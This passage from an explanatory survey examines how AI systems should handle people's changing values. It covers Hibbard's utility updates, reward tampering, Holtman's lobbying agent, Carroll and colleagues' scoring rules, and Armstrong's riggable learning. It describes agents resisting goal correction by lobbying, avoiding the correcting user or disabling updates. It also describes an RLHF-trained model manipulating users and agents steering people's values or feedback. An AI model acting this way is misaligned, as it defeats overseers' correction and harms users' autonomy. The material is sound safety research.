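where μ(s) is the probability of a future taste *s*. For year 5 of the example, having both houses available is worth 0.23 × 10 + 0.77 × 8, or about 8.5, while the town alone is worth 7.1. The difference is the value of being able to choose once the taste is known. An assistant that scores year 5 by today's values leaves this out.

An assistant can also apply old values by accident. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models keep up with a user whose preferences change. It uses real-time scoring, so the right answer is the response that best fits the user's current state. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. When a preference changes, the user mentions the life event behind it, such as a promotion to chief executive, but doesn't state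 the new preference. The old preference is one of the five possible answers.

All 25 models were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and they chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history. But for two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points. This suggests the models had failed to infer the new preference rather than favoured the old one on principle.

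The same project gives a rough idea of how often preferences change. Li and colleagues asked 160 people to rate everyday preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of 470 events, at least two of the six related ratings changed by three or more points on a seven-point scale. Some of this change may be noise, and tastes in food or leisure probably change more easily than values do.

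### Hibbard's judge from the present

Real-time scoring has a serious weakness if the assistant can influence what the person values. If the assistant could keep the person at values A permanently, ten years in the country would score 100, more than any plan so far. Which values the assistant would favor depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the designers tripled every score under B, the assistant would do best by converting the person to B at once.

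Bill Hibbard, whose early happy-faces proposal had a similar flaw, published a response in 2012, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*. The paper divides the work between two agents. The first learns a model of the world and the people in it but takes no actions. The second uses this model to choose actions. For each possible future, it has a simulation of each person rate their life there from 0 to 1, then combines the ratings into one score.

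In the first version of this scheme, the simulated people who give the ratings live in the future they rate. The agent could therefore raise its score by making people easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard simulates each person as they were when the designers created the agent. This simulated person explores the future through an interactive display with sound, then rates it. Nothing the agent later does to people can change these judges. In the notation above, d is the agent's creation date for every outcome.

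*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) writes the result as a utility function with three arguments: the record from which the agent learned its model, the date of the people who judge, and the history they judge. The first two arguments separate better knowledge of people's values from change in those values. The first changes when the agent learns more about what people valued at the start, and the second changes when the agent adopts the values people hold at a later date.

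Hibbard accepts that viewing a future is less accurate than living in it, but expects people in general to recognise a catastrophe when they see one. This is plausible for catastrophes but less so for a choice of house. The simulated visit is short, so an agent that searches many futures for high ratings will tend to find the ones that look best on a short visit. Fixing the date also doesn't remove every reason to influence people. Carroll and colleagues show that initial scoring can reward influence too.

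Hibbard also fixes the list of people who judge. Suppose three people rate some future 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and the agent maximises the plain average, which is 0.6. If newcomers counted, the agent could create ten people who rate everything at 1 and raise the average to 0.91. If people dropped off the list when they died, the death of the least satisfied person would raise it to 0.85. Hibbard therefore counts only the people alive at the creation date, and assigns a rating of zero to anyone the model predicts will be dead at the date of judging. Under that rule, the same death lowers the average to 0.57.

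### Updating the goal

A system that kept these judges forever would serve the values of its creation date long after people had abandoned them. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that aligning a system to a snapshot of preferences risks misrepresenting people's longer-term commitments. Hibbard asks whether anyone today would want a world run on the prejudices of past centuries. He thinks keeping the values fixed is a bigger risk than letting the agent's goal change, so he has the agent redefine its utility function periodically, perhaps at every time step. At each update, the agent relearns its model and people's values. He suggests it could also revise the list of people, with the current members deciding by consensus who counts as human. Each update moves the evaluation date forward to the time of that update, and the agent scores all later outcomes by the values of that date.

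In the house example, yearly updates work well if the person can move. The assistant starts with the country, keeps it in year 1, and switches to the town in year 2, when P(A) has fallen below one half. This scores 70.6 under real-time scoring, the same as the best plan with a date fixed in advance. But suppose a landlord offers a small discount for a ten-year lease that nobody can cancel. In year 0 the assistant scores all ten years by the person's present values, so it signs. The update in year 2 then comes too late for the person to move, and the ten years score about 45.

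The assistant might want the lease even without a discount. If it foresees the updates, it expects two years in the country followed by eight in town. That future scores 56.8 by its year-0 values, whereas ten years in the country would score 76, so preventing the move is worth up to 19.2 points to it. Its current goal conflicts with the one it will have after the update.

Hibbard saw that periodically redefining the agent's utility function might seem to contradict his proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility will not choose to modify its own utility function. He replies that the proof covers changes the agent chooses by weighing them against its current goal. The periodic redefinition is part of the designers' definition of the agent, so it happens whether or not the current goal favours it.

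The agent has no say in an update when it comes, but it chooses all its actions between updates, and some of them affect the result of the next update or whether it can happen at all. The assistant could sign the lease, damage the mechanism that carries out the update, or discourage the person from meeting anyone who might lead them to enjoy company. If P(A) stays at 0.7, each update will confirm the choice of the country. The built-in updates therefore give the agent a reason to keep people as they are, even though fixing the evaluation date removed its reason to make them easier to please.

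Hibbard concedes much of this in the same book. He warns that an agent might conclude that it should remove the updates from its own definition to do better by its current utility function. He treats this as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent that maximises something under a constraint will look for ways to remove the constraint.

Whether an agent has a reason to influence its future reward function depends on whether it takes future updates into account when it plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) analyses agents that score the whole future by their current reward function, as Hibbard's agent does between updates. It assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, carries no information about what will happen, and scores only states of the world. Under these assumptions, an agent that foresees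 updates can have no reason to influence its future reward function except to preserve the current one. An agent that plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions has no reason to influence the future one at all.

Everitt and Hutter give the example of a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The best plan for an agent that foresees the correction is to avoid the user and collect rocks. An agent that ignores the possibility has no reason to detour, so it passes the user, is corrected, and collects diamonds. Designers may get either kind of agent without intending to. Everitt and Hutter suggest that Q-learning, a standard training method, may naturally produce agents that ignore updates,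 and that some variants of another method, SARSA, may produce agents that foresee them.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) simulates a similar conflict in a car factory over 25 time steps. The agent's first goal gives two points for each petrol car and one for each electric car. After the sixth step, people replace it with a goal that deducts two points for each petrol car and still gives one for each electric car. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby to delay the change of goal.

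A step of lobbying loses the agent two points, but each step of delay gains it ten, because ten petrol cars earn 20 under the old goal and ten electric cars earn 10 under the new one. An agent with built-in updates lobbied at every nonzero level of lobbying power that Holtman tried, and with enough power it prevented the change of goal. This agent scored each step by the goal then in force, whereas Hibbard's would score the whole future by its current goal. Both methods give the same totals here because an electric car earns one point under both goals.

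Holtman also built an agent that is indifferent to updates and that plans as if its goal would never change. In the same factory it never lobbied, but ignoring the coming update caused other problems. In one run it stopped production just before the update to build extra petrol-car machinery that it never used. In another it skipped maintenance on the electric-car machinery, which later broke beyond repair. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and adds a penalty to the agent's goals to make it do the maintenance. The assistant that takes the ten-year lease for a small discount makes the same kind of mistake.

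Hibbard's reply therefore leaves designers to choose between an agent that foresees the updates, and so has a reason to resist them, and one that ignores them and may use up options people would want under their later values. Designers could make the second agent safer by rewarding it for keeping choices reversible, but they would have to decide which choices matter before knowing what people will come to value.

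### A filter for changes in people

In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) later tried to avoid the conflict by changing how the agent evaluates actions. The agent learns from a record of its past actions and how well each turned out, as judged by the people who lived just before that action. Because the evaluation date moves along the record, the agent learns to predict scores that follow people's changing values, and updating no longer conflicts with its goal. But the agent can then once again gain by altering people, so Hibbard adds a filter that gives a value of zero to past actions that raised people's scores by changing their values.

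To apply the filter, the agent compares two ratings of the history that followed an action, one by people as they were before the action and one by people as they were at a later date. If the later people rate the same events more highly, the agent attributes the increase to the action. Hibbard offers three versions of the test. The strictest rejects an action if the later rating is higher at any date, another is based on the average difference, and the third is based on whether the difference tends to grow. He doesn't expect a proof that the filter will prevent harmful actions in future, since that depends on how well the agent generalises from its record, but he thinks designers may be able to estimate the probability that it will.

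The filter has a more basic problem when something other than the agent changes people's values. Suppose the assistant has placed many people in town, all like the one in the example. By their values before the move, town life scores 5.2 a year on average, and by their values five years later it scores 7.1. The later ratings are higher at every date and the difference keeps growing, so all three versions of the test give the choice of town a value of zero. The country passes because its rating falls from 7.6 to 3.8. The assistant would learn to put everyone in the country, the worst of the three plans by real-time scoring, although it had done nothing to change anyone's values. To avoid this, the filter would have to compare people's later values with those they would have developed without the action, which is close to how Carroll and colleagues define influence.

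## Eight rules for whose values count, compared

Carroll and colleagues present a model of how people's values develop with and without an AI, and use it to compare eight rules for scoring outcomes when values change. Three of the rules are real-time, initial and final scoring. The others limit the AI's influence, treat one set of values as correct, or look for plans that no set of values would reject. They find that each rule either rewards influence that people may not want or is so restrictive that the AI often does nothing.

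### A model in which actions can change values

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It contains the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- S, the states of the world
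- Θ, the value states, meaning the different sets of values the person could have
- A, the actions available to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the transition model, which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* while the person's values move from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each value state

A single action can therefore change the world and the person at once. Each reward function evaluates every step, including steps when the person holds other values. Someone might object today to something they would welcome after changing, and the model can represent both opinions.

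Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from studying the person now. They call θ a "cognitive state" because it can include beliefs and moods as well as values, so a move from θ to θ′ might be a change in values, better knowledge or just tiredness. They would prefer to model beliefs separately where possible, but point out that designers would still need a scoring rule under which the AI gains nothing by deceiving people.

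In the model, the AI also knows every reward function and the whole transition model. No real system does, but this assumption keeps problems of inference out of the comparison.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural values. The two sets of values score each step as follows:

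| Action | By Bob's natural values | By his influenced values |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

The best plan by Bob's natural values is never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. The best plan by his influenced values is always to show them, even if he has stopped being one. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no plan is best by every reachable reward function. A reward function is reachable if at least one plan gives the person some chance of coming to hold it.

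Treating Bob's values as one more fact about the world does not settle which values should count. Each state would become a pair (s, θ), and a single reward function would score every step from that pair, but as Carroll and colleagues point out, somebody still has to write that function. Bob's values may move from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ during a step, and the step may score differently under each. The obvious choice is to use θₜ, but that is real-time scoring, and the designers would need a reason to ignore θₜ₊₁ and every other value state. If they make no choice, the question stays open. The extended model also makes the question harder to express, because it has no notation for what natural Bob thinks of a step that happens while he is a conspiracy theorist.

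Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can convert any DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP once they have chosen a rule. The conversion extends each state to include the history so far, sets the reward to zero until the last step, and sets the final reward to the score that the rule gives the complete history. The best plans are the same in both models. But the conversion needs the rule as an input, so it can't help designers choose one.

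### The rules

In the table, R(θ, t) is step *t*'s score under value state θ. The person's values are θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θ_H at the end, after H steps. Where the outcome is uncertain, the AI maximises the average.

| Rule | What the AI maximises | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment should judge it |
| Final | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | People often judge better in hindsight |
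| Initial | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | If later values don't count, the AI should have no reason to change them |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ if the AI does nothing) × R(θ, t) | People's values should count as they would have developed without the AI |
| Constrained real-time | The real-time total, among plans that leave values developing as they would if the AI did nothing | With influence ruled out, real-time scoring looks safe |
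| Myopic | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to change people for later gain |
| Privileged | Σₜ R(θ*, t) for one chosen value state θ* | Some values are the correct ones to serve |
| ParetoUD | No single total; the plan must be at least as good as inaction by every reachable value state | The AI should not leave people worse off by any values they might hold |

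### Scoring by the values of a date

Suppose the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories at each of H steps. Under the real-time rule, the first step scores −100, because Bob still has his natural values, and each of the other H − 1 steps scores 100, for a total of 100(H − 2). The same plan scores −100H by his initial values and 100H by his final values. If the AI does nothing, Bob keeps his natural values and all three rules give 10H.

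| Steps | Always influence, real-time | Always influence, initial | Always influence, final | Do nothing, any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Under real-time scoring, influencing Bob is the best plan from three steps onwards. Any score for doing nothing from just above 0 to 33 would put the switch to influencing him at the same point. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time scoring to recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

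Real-time scoring can favor a plan that is worse under every value state. In another of their examples, inaction scores 5 per step and influence scores 0 under a person's starting values. Under the values that influence produces, inaction scores 25 and influence scores 20. Inaction scores higher under both sets of values, but the influenced values give both actions higher scores, so the best ten-step plan under real-time scoring is to influence the person nine times and then stop. That plan totals 185, against 50 for inaction throughout. It scores 5 against 50 under the starting values alone, and 205 against 250 under the influenced values alone.

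Carroll and colleagues argue that higher real-time scores would show Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if scores can be added over time and compared between value states, and that both assumptions are disputed. The house example also depended on comparability, since tripling every score under values B reversed the decision. Letting natural Bob object more strongly when the AI plans further ahead wouldn't help, because influenced Bob could then exaggerate too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

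Final scoring leaves even more room for influence because it ignores the person's earlier objections. It favours influencing Bob even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues also give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant maximises her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries may work better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

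Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models on people's ratings, resembles final scoring because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get a higher rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes training a language model that already had safety training to get a thumbs-up from users. The reward rose, but in rare cases the model also manipulated or deceived particular users, including one whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction. So rewarding approval can produce manipulation outside toy examples, though getting someone to approve of an answer need not change what they value.

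Initial scoring protects Bob if he starts with his natural values. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best plan under this rule is to keep him one. If he returned to his natural values by chance, the AI would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his values from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, because Bob would report that he wants to stay as he is.

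They also describe lock-in in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person's preference for handling onions over serving dishes runs from 0 to 1. It moves halfway towards 1 each time they put an onion in a pot and halfway towards 0 each time they serve a dish. A player who starts at 0 might add an onion to improve the score. That would raise their preference to 0.5 and make them want to handle more onions, which is bad by their initial values. A robot that uses initial scoring would therefore block them, even when the onion would have helped the score.

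Real-time scoring causes the opposite problem in the same kitchen. A dish needs three onions but only one serving, so it is worth up to 28 points to someone who loves onions and 26 to someone who loves serving. The robot can raise its score by blocking the plates until the person gives up and learns to like onions.

### The reluctant poet

Initial scoring can give the AI a reason to move people away from their starting values, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. If an AI assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and find that he dislikes the life.

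Poetry is worth the encouragement by Derek's initial values, so the best plan under initial scoring is to encourage him at every step. His values then change, and each further step as a poet scores −10 by his new values. Initial scoring ignores this change, which is a side effect of the poetry and gains the assistant nothing. The plan would stay the same even if the later score were −1,000 a step, so initial scoring puts no limit on how unhappy the person may become.

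The house could have the same effect. Suppose a person is known for certain to have values A (mainly quiet). A year in the country would make them so lonely that they adopt values B (mainly company), while living in town wouldn't change their values. Over ten years, initial scoring gives the country 100 and the town 40, so the assistant picks the country. Real-time scoring gives the country 10 for the first year and 2 for each of the other nine, for a total of 28, compared with 40 for the town.

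Final scoring leads to a stranger plan for Derek, in which the assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops. He returns to his old ambition in time for the rule to use it to score all the years he spent disliking poetry.

### Rules that try to keep influence out

Carroll and colleagues say that a plan influences a person if it changes the probability of any path their values might take, compared with a plan of always doing nothing. Natural shifts scoring uses the values the person would have under that do-nothing plan. In the house example, freezing the person at values A would raise the real-time score of ten years in the country from 45.0 to 100. Under natural shifts, the score stays at 45.0 because it is still calculated with the usual yearly chance that the person's values change to B. The best plan is again two years in the country followed by the town.

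Unlike initial scoring, this rule allows for ordinary change, but it doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the rule scores his whole life by that ambition and recommends the encouragement. Natural shifts scoring also gives an AI no credit for helping people develop better values than they would have reached alone.

The constrained real-time rule handles Derek's case by allowing only plans that leave his values on their natural path. But few plans may pass this test. A tutor who gets a pupil interested in chemistry has changed what the pupil values, and a therapy chatbot may exist to change what its users value. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the rule allows only doing nothing.

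Myopic scoring considers only the current step. An AI that uses it doesn't show natural Bob conspiracy theories, because doing so scores −100 now and the later gains don't count. But it still encourages Derek, because the next step towards poetry scores highly under his present ambition. Myopic scoring therefore prevents only some kinds of influence, and it makes the AI less capable at anything that needs planning.

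### Choosing the right values, or asking all of them

Designers could instead decide which values are correct and score everything by those. This privileged rule covers attempts to correct for people's biases and proposals to serve an idealised version of the person who knows more and thinks faster. Carroll and colleagues don't object to it when the designers choose well. The choice seems easy in Bob's case, but it has to come from outside the model. Serving a set of values also doesn't ensure that the person keeps them. For example, an assistant that privileges Derek's ambition will encourage him until he loses that ambition.

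ParetoUD considers every reachable value state instead of choosing among them. A plan is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction under every one of these states. Among the plans that pass, ParetoUD keeps only those that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing plan is at least as good under every value state and better under at least one. The rule never adds scores from different value states, so it needs no common scale, and tripling every score under values B would not change which plans it keeps.

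The rule's result depends heavily on how good inaction is. Suppose the assistant can leave the person in their present flat or sign a ten-year lease on one of the two houses. The country scores 10 a year under A and 2 under B, and the town scores 4 and 8. If the flat scores 3 a year under both, only the town passes. If the flat scores 5, neither house passes and the assistant does nothing. If it scores 1, both houses pass, and the rule doesn't determine which to lease because the country scores higher under A and the town scores higher under B.

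Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD as too conservative and claim that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes the first test, since it can't be worse than itself, but it fails the second if some other plan is better by every value state. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and staying stuck is the worst outcome by all three sets of values Taylor might have. ParetoUD therefore requires the AI to encourage one of the careers, though it doesn't determine which. Kanwal and Tran are still right that the rule would often recommend doing nothing, because people's possible values rarely agree this well.

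Greater persuasive ability can also make ParetoUD more restrictive, because a plan must be acceptable under every value state the AI could produce, including those it never will. For example, a plan to help Bob find reliable news might pass at first. If the assistant then becomes able to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, the plan would fail because, as a conspiracy theorist, he would hate it.

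### How much depends on the examples

Carroll and colleagues work out the best plan under each rule in five small examples. In one, clickbait scores well with readers who still trust a news feed but leaves them disillusioned. In another, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so he aims for three or four, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The table shows four of the examples, starting from each person's original values.

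| Rule | Bob | Derek | News feed | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Leave alone |
| Final | Influence | Encourage until the last step | News | Leave alone |
| Initial, or privileged with the starting values | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Raise target to 3 |
| Natural shifts | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait | Raise target to 3 |
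| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait while readers trust the feed | Raise target to 4 |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Raise target to 3 |

Carroll and colleagues mark each plan as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and warn that these are their own judgements. By their marks, every rule except constrained real-time and ParetoUD produces an undesirable plan in at least one example. One such case shows that a rule isn't safe everywhere, but not how often it would go wrong in practice. Some of the marks are debatable. For example, Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and many people would say he was entitled to make that choice.

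The ambiguity also depends on the numbers. If influenced Bob scored everything at −100, doing nothing would be best by both sets of values. Carroll and colleagues defend their figures as what a learning method might plausibly infer if it asked Bob to rate each possibility. It is believable that a conspiracy theorist would want more conspiracy theories.

These examples give less support to the other half of their finding, that the remaining rules are too cautious. Constrained real-time scoring leaves people alone in all of them, and Carroll and colleagues rate the results as acceptable or nearly so. Taylor's example illustrates the problem better, because if it ran for more than one step, constrained real-time scoring would leave Taylor stuck, which is the worst outcome by all of Taylor's possible values. The broader argument is that many useful systems, such as tutors, exist to change people.

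ParetoUD isn't always cautious either. In Charlie's case, it selects the plan that makes him more anxious. Once he aims for three units, he drinks two, which is closer to any of his possible targets than one unit was. But he now misses a higher target and worries about it, so his own score falls from −1 a day to −5. The rule compares plans by one set of values at a time, so it never compares how Charlie feels before the change with how he feels after it. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and mark the result as hard to assess.

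### Two cases with the same mathematics

The fifth example involves Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once a nudge has energised her, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. The scores and transitions are identical to those in Bob's example, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories.

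Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want the other AI to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the scores and the transition model can recommend both. Keswani and colleagues draw a similar distinction for moral preferences. They think an AI should follow legitimate changes and perhaps ignore others. To apply this distinction, a system would need information about why the preference changed.

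A natural objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, and that a fuller description would fix this. Carroll and colleagues agree that something is missing but doubt that designers could list everything relevant for a system that deals with all of life. They show that scores and transitions are not enough, but not whether a modest amount of extra information would help much.

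They acknowledge that their reward functions score what happens in the world, so Bob has no direct way to object to having his values changed. Letting him make a one-off objection would only delay the influence. Suppose natural Bob could deduct 1,000 points from the AI's reward for converting him. Under real-time scoring, always influencing him would then total 100(H − 2) − 1,000, which exceeds the 10H for doing nothing once H reaches 14 steps. To prevent the influence, designers would have to treat his objection as a veto, and then decide whether Diana gets one too.

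### What counts as doing nothing

Natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD all need a description of what happens if the AI does nothing. This is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a recommender based on upvotes would show it by default. They concede that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

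The result depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the platform's default had been clickbait. Readers would then become disillusioned, and constrained real-time scoring would require the AI to disillusion them just as the default would, since preventing this would count as influence. ParetoUD would also choose clickbait, because by a trusting reader's values clickbait is better than news at every step, and any plan that included news would rank below the default and be rejected. These two rules produced no undesirable plans in the five examples partly because the baseline was favourable.

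Carroll and colleagues think the idea of inaction is still useful for analysing influence in theory. They add that designers have more reason to be careful when nobody can say what inaction would be. Kanwal and Tran would let the baseline depend on the setting. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing the pupil's development with what a human tutor would have produced. They also note that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. Both points are sensible, but someone must then decide what counts as good teaching or a harmful path, and the baseline was supposed to avoid that kind of decision.

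### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran's main proposal is to limit influence without banning it. At each step, they measure the distance between the person's average values under the AI's plan and under the baseline plan:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under the AI's plan, average θₜ under the baseline)

A plan is admissible only if Δ(t) never exceeds a maximum step size and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within a budget B. The AI then chooses the admissible plan that maximises its estimate of the person's well-being. The budget allows the tutor and the therapist, whom constrained real-time scoring would forbid. But it limits only how far people's values move, regardless of direction, so Bob's conversion and Diana's exercise habit would use up the same amount.

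Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, one of which can separate conspiracy theories from a nudge to exercise. Their model tracks the person's beliefs apart from their values, and a plan must not be expected to increase factual error in the beliefs that shape what the person wants. This would normally rule out conspiracy theories but not the nudge. The constraint wouldn't help Derek, who already knows that poetry may not make him happy.

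Another constraint might protect Derek, the unhappy poet. It requires that the person, judging by their values at the end, would not strongly prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. Derek would reject his years of poetry, so the plan would fail this test. But the assistant could stop encouraging him just before the end, as it does under final scoring, and his old ambition would return in time for him to approve. Kanwal and Tran note that designers could instead require approval over a longer period, which would make this tactic harder. They leave others to set the budget, the baseline and the tolerance for regret.

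The budget has a further weakness when an AI serves many people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could represent the changing values of a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies how closely AI systems should align with people across a population whose members differ and influence one another. If designers applied Kanwal and Tran's formula to such a population, it would compare only the averages. An AI that pushed half its users towards one extreme and half towards the other could leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget. Carroll and colleagues' stricter constraint would detect this, because it compares the probabilities of every path that people's values might take.

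## When the AI's own actions can change the values

In the house example, a person with values A (mainly quiet) was likely to change to values B (mainly company), and the assistant did not influence the change. Under real-time scoring, the town was the best single home, with 67.5 points over ten years.

Suppose the assistant can also change the person's values. It books their free weekends for walks, sends them articles about birdsong and brings up traffic noise whenever they mention moving. If this gives them values A at the start and keeps those values in place, every year in the country scores 10 and the total is 100. By this calculation, the assistant should choose persuasion over the town as long as the effort subtracts less than 32.5 points.

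An assistant that asks about the person's values every year, and moves the person when those values change, scores 86.2 without influencing them. Persuasion that works perfectly still scores 13.8 more, but even imperfect persuasion can be worth trying. If it only lowers the yearly chance of change from 20% to 3%, ten years in the country scores about 69, which is still more than the town.

The formula doesn't distinguish between persuading the person and finding them a better house. The transition model includes the assistant's effects on the person as well as on everything else, and a persuaded person really is content in the country, judged by the values they then hold. A more accurate model doesn't solve this, because it also makes the assistant better at finding persuasion that works.

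### Changing the person or biasing the evidence

An assistant can also raise its score without changing what the person values, by interfering with the evidence it learns from. In the first version of the example, values are fixed, A has a probability of 0.7, and a frank answer before signing gives an average score of 94. Suppose the assistant can instead ask, "Wouldn't you love to wake up to birdsong?" Everyone says yes, and the designers' rules of evidence treat a yes as proof of values A. The assistant therefore expects to score 100 by asking this leading question, and prefers it to a frank one. But there is still a 0.3 chance that the person has values B, so the country is worth only 76 on average.

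Better rules of evidence would solve this. An assistant that recognised the question as leading would ignore the answer and keep P(A) at 0.7. But no rule of evidence will stop an assistant from changing the person's values, because the person then does have values A and the evidence for them is accurate. To prevent that, designers have to decide whose values count, as the eight scoring rules are meant to do, or limit what the assistant may do to people.

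### Motivated value selection

An agent that learns its values while it works already has some values, and it can use them to steer what it learns next. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. A powerful agent might bribe or threaten the people who answer its questions, or take over the channel and send itself the answers. A weaker one could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use words that they understand differently. It could also choose examples that favour the values it prefers. For instance, people tend to judge pulling a lever to divert a train towards one person differently from pushing someone in front of it, so an agent that generalises from such cases could pick whichever one supports the conclusion it wants.

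Under Dewey's formula, Armstrong's agent asked whether cakes or deaths were good before it baked one cake or caused three deaths. Armstrong shows that the formula is not enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that, if it asks, people will say that cakes are good. Asking then leads to one cake and a score of 1. If it doesn't ask, it still gives cakes and deaths a 50% chance each of being good, so causing three deaths scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking, even though it already knows what the answer would be. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to ask.

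This agent violates conservation of expected evidence, because it can predict which way its probabilities will move but hasn't updated them. Armstrong's first fix applies the rule to values. Whatever action the agent considers, the probability it expects to assign later to each candidate utility function must equal the probability it assigns now. An agent that is sure it will hear "cake" must then already believe that cake is the right answer, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant.

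A gap remains where facts and values mix. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is the easy one before it acts. It plans to make three of whatever is easy, which has an even chance of being good, so it expects 1.5. Then it learns that a reliable source is about to tell it, "The good option is the hard one." After hearing this, it would make one of the hard thing and score 1, so it has a reason to avoid the source. Yet its overall probabilities for cake and death would stay at 50–50 either way, so the first repair doesn't detect the problem. Armstrong therefore requires the balance to hold given any fact *h*:

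E[P(U | h, a)] = P(U | h), for every utility function U and every action a

where E means the expected value. Under this condition, the agent can't gain by steering its own learning. Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies it, and suspects that it may be too strict to be useful.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give more general definitions. They treat a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given a complete history. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of actions can change the reward function it will end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the agent only ever discovers facts that its actions don't affect:

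P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here R is a reward function, *h* is a history and μ is a possible environment. The environment alone determines which reward function is right, and the agent uses the history only to work out which environment it is in.

In their example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent names. Banking is easier, so it brings a reward of 10, and medicine brings 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

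| What the child knows beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

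When the parents agree, there is a single fact to discover, and the child can learn it from either parent. When the child knows that they disagree, choosing whom to ask means choosing a career, so the child asks the mother. The child would do so even if asking her subtracted one point whatever the career, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. But under either reward function alone, asking the father is better because it avoids the penalty.

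Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions. Carroll and colleagues found a similar fault in real-time scoring, which can favour a plan that scores worse by every set of values the person might hold.

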